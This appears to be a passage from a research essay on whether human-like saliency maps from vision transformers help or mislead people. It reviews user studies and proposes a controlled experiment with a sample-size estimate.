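Many residents preferred to examine the scan themselves before checking the map. They also wanted to know why the model had highlighted a region. One said, "Just telling me where to look isn't enough." Colin and colleagues had found the same limitation with the foxes.

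Both experiments compared the guidance with no guidance, so they can't show whether the gaze-trained ViT's map was more useful than an ordinary ViT's. They also measured how well residents diagnosed the disease, not how well residents could predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

### Why a familiar map could help or mislead

Familiar patterns are easy to read. *ExSum* (2022) treats agreement with human expectations as a sign that an explanation is understandable, but not that it is correct.

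Even a map that highlights the right region can mislead, because the reader has to guess which features the model used there. Suppose a map is bright on a dog's face. A person recognises the face by its eyes and snout, and may assume the model does too. If the model uses the texture of the fur, the reader will wrongly expect it to recognise a shaved dog. A map that highlighted a patch of fur on the dog's back would look stranger, but might lead the reader to the right explanation.

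It isn't clear how strongly this familiarity affects trust. Selvaraju and colleagues found that people who saw two maps side by side preferred the one that fitted the named object. But when Kim and colleagues showed one Grad-CAM map at a time, how well it covered the object barely correlated with participants' confidence in the prediction. People may notice that one map looks more sensible than another without relying on that impression when they see only one. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports that attention-based explanations didn't increase trust, even in tasks where attention was faithful, while other kinds of explanation did.

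### The comparison that is missing

Knights's original and tuned ViTs would be good models for a direct test because their accuracy is nearly the same. One model's mistakes might still be easier to predict than the other's, so the researcher should use only photographs on which both models give the same answer with similar confidence. Participants would then see the same pictures and answers, and only the maps would differ.

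Separate groups would see rollout maps from the original model, the tuned model or the shuffled control, or no map. Another group would see human fixation maps, which contain no information about the model. If that group predicted the answers as well as the group with tuned maps, the benefit would come from directing people to useful parts of the picture, not from explaining the ViT. A further group should see a gradient-based map for comparison. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) offers a suitable extra task, in which people look at a heat map over a picture of several objects and name the class it indicates.

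Participants should first predict the model's answers on new pictures without maps, as in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, and then use maps to decide which answers to accept. The second task should include equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose people with the original maps accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while people with the tuned maps accept 80% and 65%. The tuned maps would have increased trust but reduced the share of correct decisions from 60% to 57.5%.

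The researcher could also vary how accurate the maps are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this for time series, using heat maps that overlap 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determines the class. With images, the researcher could plant a shortcut so that the correct region is known. Comparing human-looking and strange-looking maps at each level of accuracy would then show whether people miss more errors when a map looks human.

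Such an experiment would need more than the roughly 30 people per group that Colin and colleagues had. If each person makes 21 predictions and the true success rate is 60%, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, the researcher would need at least 72 people in each, and more if people differ in skill at the task.
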